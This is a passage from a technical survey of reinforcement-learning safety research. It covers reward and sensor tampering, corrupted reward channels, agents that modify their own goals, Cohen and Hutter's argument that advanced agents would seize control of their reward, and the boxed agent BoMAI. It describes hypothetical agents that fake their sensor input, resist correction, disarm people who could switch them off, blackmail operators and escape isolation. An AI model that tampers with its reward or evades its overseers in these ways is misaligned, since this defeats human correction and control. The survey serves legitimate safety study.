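where the square bracket is 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise. The agent's average later belief in each candidate equals its present belief, as Dewey's condition for value learners requires. The value of a consistent action reduces to $\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, and the observed reward has dropped out. The agent still learns from the reward that actually arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to open it gives no information about whether it contains milk, but seeing the milk does.

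In the chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. Losing is worth −1 under the true candidate, $u_1$, and 1 under $u_2$. Both candidates assign 0 to the neutral position, and the agent gives $u_1$ a probability of 2/3.

| Action | Observed reward | Value without the restriction | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, sensors intact | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, sensors intact | −1 (chance 2/3) or 1 (chance 1/3) | −1/3 | Yes |
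| Lose, sensors stuck at 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensors at 1, because a reward of 1 for losing would prove that $u_2$ is the goal. The restriction removes that option because $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 and $C$ assigns it only 1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

Some delusions remain consistent, such as sensors stuck at 0 in the neutral position, where both candidates assign 0. The agent gains nothing from this delusion, and Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent with no incentive to tamper with its sensors will not do so by accident. They also list sensors stuck at 0 as consistent in the lost position, but this contradicts their definition, because neither candidate assigns 0 to a loss.

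### What the condition demands of the designer

The designer has to supply $B$, which any agent that plans with a model needs, and a prior $C(u)$ that agrees with $B$ wherever the sensors are intact. The designer does not have to list forbidden actions or find the sensors inside the agent's model. This helps when the model is a neural network, whose internal representation of the world may be unreadable.

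Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving the prior from $B$ in a few states where the designer is sure that the sensors work. In the chess example, one lost position is enough. If $B$ predicts a reward of −1 there with probability 2/3, then $u_1$ must have a prior of 2/3. In general, each trusted state gives one linear equation per reward level, so the number of trusted states must be at least the number of candidates divided by the number of reward levels.

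They tried this in a small program with 10 candidate utility functions and 7 reward levels from −3 to 3. Its 20 states combined five situations with four sensor settings. Two well-chosen trusted states were enough to recover the prior. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensors showed 3. Under most parameter settings, only states with intact sensors were consistent for the restricted agent. Both agents knew in advance what every sensor setting did, so the program illustrates the theorem but does not test whether an agent could learn such a model.

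The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether a universal mixture over environments and another over utility functions could be consistent enough for a version of AIXI. A large class of candidate utility functions also includes the function whose value is whatever the sensors show. That function fits every observation, and an agent that believes it is the true utility function has a reason to rewire its sensors. They suggest that its prior weight may be too small to matter, or that designers could admit only functions that barely depend on the state of the sensors.

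### Corrupt reward channels

Value reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can predict how a change to its sensors will affect its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that do not know which rewards to trust. A seized signal, a software bug or a faulty sensor may corrupt the reward. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

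They add a corruption function $c_s$ for each state to the usual Markov decision process. If $\dot r(s)$ is the true reward of state $s$, the agent observes

$$\hat r(s) = c_s(\dot r(s)).$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the true rewards. Its first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If the true rewards and the corruption can be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

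Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 in the kitchen. These may be the true rewards, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.8, with the corruption replacing each reward r with 1 − r. The robot cannot tell the two cases apart from its observations. Over 100 steps, staying in the shower gives a regret of 0 in the first case and 80 in the second, and staying in the kitchen gives the reverse. Dividing the time equally gives a regret of 40 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a lower regret.

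The agent therefore needs some assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that a known set of safe states always shows the true reward, and that at most $q$ of the other, risky states are corrupt. Even then, treating reward as evidence can fail. They construct environments with $n$ risky states in which an agent that maximizes its expected true reward has an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step (0.96 out of a possible 1 when $n = 25$), the same as that of an agent that maximizes observed reward.

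Such an agent visits every state and settles in the one that looks best according to its prior. It could see the same rewards in another world where that state is the worst and the worst-looking state is the best. Two corrupt states are enough to produce this. The agent's guess is right in some worlds, but it cannot tell whether it is in one of them.

### Decoupled feedback and quantilization

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence from other states that a corrupt state's high reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state's reward while in another. The robot could then ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

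Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the agent sees a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent sees rewards for both states from each state, and both times they are 0 and 1. At least one state is not corrupt, so the agent can be sure that these are the true rewards.

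The agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, where the majority must be correct. Its average regret then tends to 0. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations in a laboratory could satisfy this condition, as could stories about good and bad behavior, which an agent can hear in many places. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because the supervisor's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

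When no such feedback is available, randomness can help. A quantilizing agent, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor, picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$. If the agent can stay in any state, and if states with high true rewards are common, a threshold of $1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$ limits its average regret to

$$1 - \Big(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. The agent has to choose randomly among states. Choosing randomly among actions would not help if most actions led to the corrupt state.

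They tested this on a grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. The comparisons were Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and a softmax version that picks actions at random but favors those with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps over 100 runs.

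| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 in all three settings, so it appeared to be doing very well by its own signal. The quantilizing agent's results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because a run that picked the corrupt tile earned almost nothing. Choosing evenly among the special tiles would give 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The results for two and four goal tiles are near these values, but with one goal tile the agents with higher thresholds must have ended up on the corrupt tile much more often than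 even choice would predict.

Everitt and colleagues expect quantilizing to work well where a shortcut gives only slightly more reward than doing the task as intended. In another group's experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning boat. An agent that accepted a 20% lower score could choose among many ways of winning.

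### Three ways to value a future with a different goal

An agent that can alter its sensors may also be able to alter its goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, each action combines an ordinary action with a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future and in whether they expect self-modification to change their later actions.

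In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. Typing a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that is always 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent's present function values proper play at 0.5 per step and careless play at 0.1, and that the changed agent would play carelessly from the next step on. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discount weights sum to 20.

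| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects future actions from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have at each step | Its present policy | 10 | 20 |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Its present policy | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | Its present function | The changed agent | 10 | 2.4 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, and the paper proves that switching to the constant function is optimal for it after any history, whatever else it does. Afterwards it may care only about surviving to keep its maximum score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might modify or damage itself by accident, while the realistic agent resists the change.

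Hibbard had already proved that an agent has at least one best policy that never modifies its goal. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but some of its other best policies do modify the goal. The 2016 theorem is stronger because it covers every best policy of the realistic agent. Whatever changes this agent makes to itself, it still acts optimally by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. The theorem does not cover changes to the chess program that reports the score.

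The realistic agent will also resist its designers' corrections, which is a disadvantage if its original goal was wrong. If its utility function is supposed to improve as it learns, the agent may prefer to stop learning, because learning would lead its later self to pursue a goal that is worse by the standard of its present one. Everitt and Hutter's consistent agent avoids this problem by scoring each outcome with the beliefs it will hold after seeing the reward.

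### Diagrams of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) treats the reward as the output of a computer program that reads sensor data. The paper calls it reward-function tampering when an agent changes that program or the feedback that trains it, and input tampering when the agent leaves the program alone but feeds it false information, as with a delusion box.

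They analyze both with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for the rewards it maximizes and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one thing can directly influence another, while an arrow into an action shows what the agent knows when it acts. The agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions through that thing to a reward, and even then it may not have one.

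Let $A_t$ be the action, $S_t$ the state, $R_t$ the reward and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at time $t$. The designer wants the agent to earn reward along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, but an ordinary agent can also use $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The first remedy is for the agent at time $k$ to score all future states by the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad\text{in place of}\quad \sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

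Changing the later function then no longer raises the score directly. But if the agent, like the realistic agent, foresees that its later actions will follow the later function, the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ remains, and the agent has a reason to protect its present function. If it instead plans as though it would always act on its present function, the path disappears and it neither seeks nor resists a change. The 2016 paper treats this indifference, which the ignorant agent shares, as a risk of accidental damage, while the 2021 paper treats it as an advantage because it allows the user to correct the agent.

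The other remedy is to make the agent learn the goal in a way it cannot influence. In direct learning, the intended reward function is a hidden variable that the agent's actions cannot affect, and the agent treats the user's messages as evidence about it. A counterfactual agent maximizes the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy from the start.

A grid world shows the differences. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. When the agent passes the user, the function is corrected. Two other tiles switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on them.

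| Agent | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Present function, foresees changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present function, ignores changes | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
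| Counterfactual | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

In input tampering, the agent's action changes the relation between the world and the sensors, which changes the observation and then the reward. In a second grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's model-based utility so that the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the goal area and not on the pictures.

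The reward program then has to read those beliefs correctly. If one version of the agent's model encodes 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version encodes it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward program would encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world had changed. The agent should therefore also be indifferent to changes in its own model, or it will have a reason to block further training.

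These results depend on the absence of certain arrows from the diagrams. For example, they assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### If the agent's model of the reward is wrong

All these proposals require an account of how the observed reward relates to the goal, and the main objection is that this account may be wrong. In direct learning, the designer has to specify how likely each message from the user is under each possible goal. The agent cannot learn these likelihoods from experience because it never observes the goal. Everitt and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A common choice is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the goal, but this assumption does not hold for messages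 that the agent has corrupted.

Suppose the agent considers rocks and diamonds equally likely as the goal, and assumes that the user's messages are right 95% of the time. If a damaged radio link turns every message into "rocks", the agent becomes 95% sure that it should collect rocks. An agent that knew about the damage would remain at 50%. The first agent has no incentive to damage the link, because its model predicts that damage would not change the messages. Its mistake gives it an incentive only if one part of it predicts the false message while another part trusts that message. The consistency condition rules out this disagreement between $B$ and $C$, but does not correct an error they share.

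Their main answer is the counterfactual agent. It needs to predict how the user would have changed the reward function under the safe policy, but it needs no assumption about how the user's messages reflect the goal. It can learn to make this prediction from experience if the user reacts the same way in the actual and counterfactual cases. But it may ignore a real correction because the user would not have made it under the safe policy, and the direct learner may ignore one because it wrongly judges the message uninformative. Either agent may also seek information by undesirable means, such as interrogating the user by force.

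They therefore suggest combining the two remedies, so that the agent learns about the goal in a way it cannot influence and is indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the user notices that the learning has gone wrong, they can replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent has no reason to prevent this.

The 2017 paper proposes giving the agent several sources of evidence, so that one can expose errors in another. Its theorems still need a limit on how many states are corrupt, and they assume that corruption is a fixed property of each state, which the agent's actions cannot change. An agent that builds a delusion box violates this assumption, and Everitt and colleagues list that case among their open questions.

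## The argument that advanced agents intervene in their reward (2019–2022)

Ring and Orseau argued that a reward-seeking agent would use a delusion box once it was confident enough that the box existed, but they assumed that it had explored enough to reach that confidence. Between 2019 and 2022 Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, worked with Hutter and others on an argument that a capable agent would discover for itself that such a box existed.

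Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that AIXI's mixture contains every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that the reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since that hypothesis is true, they expect it to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy would let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI would find and follow it.

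AIXI is not guaranteed to learn that its reward follows the key, as this argument requires, because its predictions converge to the truth only along the history that actually occurs. As long as nobody interferes with the keyboard, the hypothesis that reward follows the key and the hypothesis that it follows the operator's opinion of AIXI's work predict the same rewards, so ordinary experience favors neither. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, *AI Magazine*, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably run an experiment to distinguish between such hypotheses.

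### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Their example avoids the hard problem of measuring how good the world is by assuming a magic box that correctly displays it as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts with no model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

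In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea), Cohen describes two hypotheses that explain the agent's past equally well. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera captures. The names refer to the distance from the agent's own computation. Other versions are possible, such as one in which the reward equals the number passing through a certain wire.

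If the distal model is right, the agent can raise its reward only by improving the world, but if the proximal model is right, the agent can raise it by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the lens.

A single experiment can distinguish them. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent puts a piece of paper with 0.3 on it between the box and the camera, the agent receives 0.3. This rules out the distal model, which predicted 0.6. In an article that The Decoder republished in 2022, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent would then focus on maximizing the number its camera sees.

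### The assumptions

Four assumptions lead the agent to run the test:

1. **Hypotheses.** The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 rounds each, and has to work out in the early rounds what earns points.
2. **Planning.** The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will give up some reward now for information that brings in more later.
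3. **Plausibility.** Before any test, the agent does not consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. **Cost.** The test is cheap.

Two more lead from the result of the test to a takeover:

5. **Opportunity.** If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some way of gaining lasting control over its reward probably exists.
6. **Contest.** A sufficiently advanced agent probably beats a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. The opponents here are the people who want to stop it.

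A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the assumptions about planning, plausibility and cost interact. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by improving the world, and would earn 1 per step if it knew that a piece of paper was enough. The test costs it the reward of one step. If $N$ steps remain and the agent gives the proximal model probability $p$, testing raises its expected total when

$$p\,(N-1)\,(1 - 0.6) > 0.6.$$

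| Steps left | The agent tests if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015% |

Cohen thinks that an agent built only to play chess would not run the test. The explanation "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than one that involves planet Earth, a computer that simulates a chess game and a way to interfere with that computer. If the longer explanation takes 40 more bits to describe, it starts with about a trillionth of the simpler one's weight, which is below every threshold in the table.

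If an agent's work requires it to understand cameras and computers, its model of the world already contains the camera, so the proximal model takes few extra bits. With 5 extra bits, $p$ is about 3%, and 100 remaining steps are enough to make the test worthwhile.

Some of this follows from AIXI's definition, and the rest is a judgment about the world or about future machines:

| Assumption | AIXI | An agent that people could build |
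|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | True if the world is computable, because the mixture contains every computable hypothesis | Plausible for an agent that must handle unfamiliar tasks |
| Planning | True, because expectimax counts the value of information | Likely by default, but designers can avoid it |
| Plausibility | Depends on the universal computer that fixes the weights | Depends on the task and the training |
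| Cost | Depends on the horizon and the environment | The same |
| Opportunity | A guess about the world | The same |
| Contest | A guess, since AIXI may know too little to win | A guess |

By definition, AIXI discards the distal model when the test contradicts it, and then attempts a takeover if doing so has the highest expected reward.

### What a bounded reward adds

Once the agent controls what its camera sees, it is in the same position as Ring and Orseau's agent with a working delusion box. Every reward is 1, and the agent can gain only more certainty that the rewards will continue.

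In Cohen's example, the agent will raise the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$ if it can. The gain is only 0.0000009, but no other use of its resources adds more. In their article, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as things that might damage the camera. More energy could always reduce these risks a little, so they conclude that the agent would want every joule on Earth for a fortress around its camera, leaving none for people to live on.

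If rewards had no upper limit, the agent would also have a reason to look for larger numbers, and by de Blanc's theorem AIXI's expected reward might not exist. The limit removes that difficulty, but the agent still has a motive to acquire power, because power makes the maximum reward more secure.

People tend to see spending energy as bad in itself. Cohen says it is unclear how to build this aversion into an agent that only maximizes reward. A designer could subtract the energy used from the number on the box, but an agent that controls the camera's view no longer receives that number.

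The upper limit also gives the agent a reason to be cautious about attempting a takeover. As with a dangerous seizure of the reward signal, an attempt whose failure would end all rewards is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds the agent's average reward for honest work. High rewards for good work would therefore deter an agent that was unsure of success. The deterrent weakens if the agent expects people to switch it off eventually, because a shutdown would lower the value of honest work.

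Cohen accepts that a weaker agent would not tamper with its reward. People would shut it down as soon as it did anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor way to maximize long-term reward. Good behavior from a weaker agent is therefore little evidence about what a stronger one would do.

The conclusion that no energy would remain for people is the weakest part of the argument. Cohen himself says that when an agent is at least $1 - 10^{-10}$ sure of maximal reward forever, doing something unprecedented becomes less attractive because it might go wrong. His example is the agent taking apart its own computer. Building a planet-wide fortress would also be unprecedented, and the agent might at some point judge that further construction adds more risk than it removes. But it would still have a reason to disarm anyone who could switch it off.

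### Objections and replies

The podcast's hosts raised several objections. One was that the agent could be taught that the piece of paper does not count, by putting it in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the marking needs its own signal, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the evidence. But this model is slightly more complicated, and he would like researchers to study whether many such steps could make the proximal model too implausible for the agent to test.

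Another objection was that the agent could change the memory cell that holds its reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would then notice the agent had stopped working and shut it down, so it would have to prevent that as well.

The hosts also asked whether other advanced AI systems could keep such an agent in check. Cohen expects this to fail if those systems are also reward maximizers. The most advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He thinks two equally capable agents would also cooperate, since a defense against comets, for example, protects both their rewards. Giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other avoids this cooperation, but he considers the balance unstable because a small advantage could decide the contest.

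Replacing the reward with another kind of evidence does not remove the ambiguity either. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches people act, infers their goal and pursues it. The agent might infer that people act to bring about good results. But their actions also reliably cause records of human-like actions to appear in the agent's machine, so it might infer that producing these records is the goal and take over the machine to keep them coming. Cohen grants that an agent may be more likely to dismiss this second explanation from the start.

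The objection that training does not produce reward maximizers is about how people build agents. It does not apply to AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition.

### Designs that break an assumption

Cohen sees the list of assumptions as a guide to safer designs, since the argument may not apply to an agent that violates one of them. He and Hutter designed a pessimistic agent, which keeps a set of models that fit its past reasonably well and rates each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. If the set is large enough, at least one model predicts a low reward for any radically new plan, so the agent avoids it. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act in its place.

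He also considers a form of quantilizing in which the agent imitates a person performing at their best. Suppose the agent aims for the best trillionth of outcomes, but is so uncertain about the person that it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to actions no human would take. Because a trillionth is far smaller than a millionth, those actions are as available to the agent as human ones, and it is in effect a maximizer again.

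Short-sighted agents avoid the problem more directly. An agent gives up reward during a takeover, and a short horizon leaves too few later steps to make up the loss, as in the choice between the reward dispenser and the blue tile.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) had already combined short-sightedness with physical isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent acts by showing text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1.

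BoMAI's life consists of episodes of $m$ steps. At step $j$ of episode $i$, it maximizes only the expected reward for the rest of that episode:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<(i,j)}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')} \;\Big|\; h_{<(i,j)}\Big].$$

The operator has to press a button to open the door, which ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI then receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Any plan that works through the outside world can therefore take effect only after all the rewards BoMAI counts have been fixed, so power outside the room is useless for increasing them. BoMAI still learns from all its past episodes, since only its objective is limited to the current one.

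Setting the reward to 0 for the remaining steps works because 0 is the lowest possible reward. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, an early exit by the operator would give BoMAI the best possible reward for the rest of the episode, so BoMAI would have a reason to make the operator leave.

BoMAI explores by letting a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode. The more it expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to ask for one. With probability 1, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, up to an arbitrarily small margin. The expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities is finite, so requests for the mentor become rare. For example, a probability of $1/i$ in episode $i$ would satisfy this condition and lead to about 7 mentor episodes in the first 1,000.

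These results require that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its initial uncertainty is finite. The hypotheses therefore have to cover the whole world in detail, so nobody could run the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI would far exceed human performance, because people probably learn only a fraction of what their observations could teach them.

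### A prior against outside plans

The room alone does not solve the problem of the two hypotheses. BoMAI might consider it possible that its reward is the number stored in a memory cell of its computer rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the past perfectly. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that alters the cell.

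Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the prior. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program with an unlimited working memory that it can use only between episodes and a second memory of $\ell$ cells, which is all it has during an episode. Its initial weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can store it in the unlimited memory and update it later. A program that tracks how BoMAI's actions affect the outside world within an episode needs extra cells.

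Suppose one hypothesis needs 1,000 cells to track the room, and another needs 1,020 because it also tracks the outside world. If they are otherwise alike and $\beta$ is 0.5, the second starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the fraction is $10^{-20}$.

BoMAI plans with only the most probable hypothesis, $\hat\nu^{(i)}$, and treats it as certain. It therefore sees no value in an experiment like the one with the piece of paper. The theorem concerns whether that hypothesis is benign, meaning that the reward it predicts does not depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in the current episode could influence:

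$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign in every episode } i \text{ after some point}\big] = 1.$$

The proof combines three claims:

1. With probability 1, the most probable hypothesis eventually predicts the actual history accurately.
2. Any hypothesis that is accurate but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does. Cohen and colleagues assume this and call it the Space Requirements Assumption.
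3. If $\beta$ is small enough, the most probable hypothesis very likely ends up using no more memory than the true environment.

A hypothesis that is accurate and uses no more memory than the truth must then be benign.

### Doubts about the boxed agent

The Space Requirements Assumption is intuitive, since modeling a room and a planet should take more memory than modeling the room alone. But an approximate model could simplify the room and use the saved memory to model the outside world. Cohen and colleagues exclude this case by applying the assumption only to extremely accurate models. As what they call a proof of concept, they looked at programs that scored above the median on OpenAI Gym, a set of test environments, and found that programs for larger environments used more memory. This test doesn't compare two models of the same room, which is what the assumption is about.

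A severe memory penalty also slows learning. A less accurate hypothesis that needs 100 fewer cells than the true one starts with $2^{100}$ times the true one's weight when $\beta$ is 0.5, and $10^{100}$ times when $\beta$ is 0.1. The agent needs more evidence to overcome the larger advantage at 0.1.

The theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the causal argument assumes that no information leaves the room while the door is closed. The design blocks all known ways for information to escape, but the end of the episode has to be secure too. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent concerned only with the next hour might break the clock so that the hour never ends, which could take much less time than a takeover.

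BoMAI also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because the operator survives the mistake and can improve the procedure, for instance by using one episode to get an answer and the next to ask for the best argument against it.

They worry more about blackmail, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They argue that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This defense works only if the operator knows what to avoid. An operator could still carry out a harmful plan unknowingly, but BoMAI gains nothing from such a plan unless it can use the danger to get reward during the episode.

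The result also applies only in the limit, so it does not rule out dangerous behavior in the early episodes. Cohen and colleagues answer informally that BoMAI will soon learn, especially in episodes led by the mentor, that opening the door ends its rewards. They expect this to happen long before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This order is plausible, but BoMAI could learn about the outside world much sooner if the operators gave it a large library to read in its first episodes.

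## Whether every goal can be written as a sum of rewards (2004–2024)

BoMAI's operator has to turn a judgment of the agent's work into one number between 0 and 1. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that one can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives (quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022). AIXI's definition relies on the same idea.

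### The case for reward, and a reply

Sutton later co-wrote the more ambitious *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward. The paper distinguishes this hypothesis, about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a goal represented by rewards, from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent every goal.

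A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. Silver and colleagues also point to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of them from the final result and discovered new opening sequences.

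"Reward Is Enough" (2021) argues that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Like Hutter, the paper notes that a person can supply the number when nobody can define the goal in advance. It adds that a designer can in principle encode any behavior by choosing rewards that induce it. It considers the choice of reward less important for intelligence, because even an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble might learn about tides, invent tools and build a corporation that collects pebbles.

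In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) compare the pebble collector with the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence that enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They also dispute that one number can stand for several objectives. Suppose a courier's reward is a weighted sum of speed and care, with weights that add up to 1. The courier can drive fast (1 for speed, 0 for care), drive carefully (0 for speed, 1 for care) or compromise (0.4 for each). The compromise always scores 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights favors the compromise.

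A reward equal to the lower of the two scores does favor it, 0.4 to 0, so the example counts against weighted sums but does not rule out other single-number rewards. Absolute priorities are a harder case. If no gain in speed may ever justify the slightest extra risk of death, a real-valued reward fails for the reason Alexander gave about the surgical robot.

Vamplew and colleagues also object that a suitable reward may exist that no one can design. Describing a squirrel as a maximizer of "survival" does not help an engineer build a reward signal that produces squirrel-like behavior. They prefer a separate reward for each objective, partly because an agent that has learned about each one can adapt quickly when people change their priorities.

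### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) formalized the dispute. It imagines a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximizes reward. It separates the question of what a task is from which signal conveys it to Bob. Alice may define her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of states and actions.

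Their results concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. For each of the three definitions, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and lights either a red or a blue lamp in each. Alice accepts "red then blue" and "blue then red". Whatever reward she attaches to each lamp in each room,

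$$V(\text{red, blue}) + V(\text{blue, red}) = V(\text{red, red}) + V(\text{blue, blue}),$$

because both sides contain the same four rewards. If both policies on the left have the maximum value, both policies on the right must have it too. Alice cannot make only the acceptable policies optimal.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. If the environment is known, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

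*The Reward Hypothesis is False* extends the criticism to three natural classes of tasks, which are those with several objectives, those that require caution about risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent is able to do as well as what it does. Exploring a cave while always keeping a way out open is a modal task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives exact conditions under which such tasks have a Markov reward. The proofs in both papers cover only Markov rewards, so they don't establish the claim in the first paper's title for an agent like AIXI.

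### Five conditions on preferences

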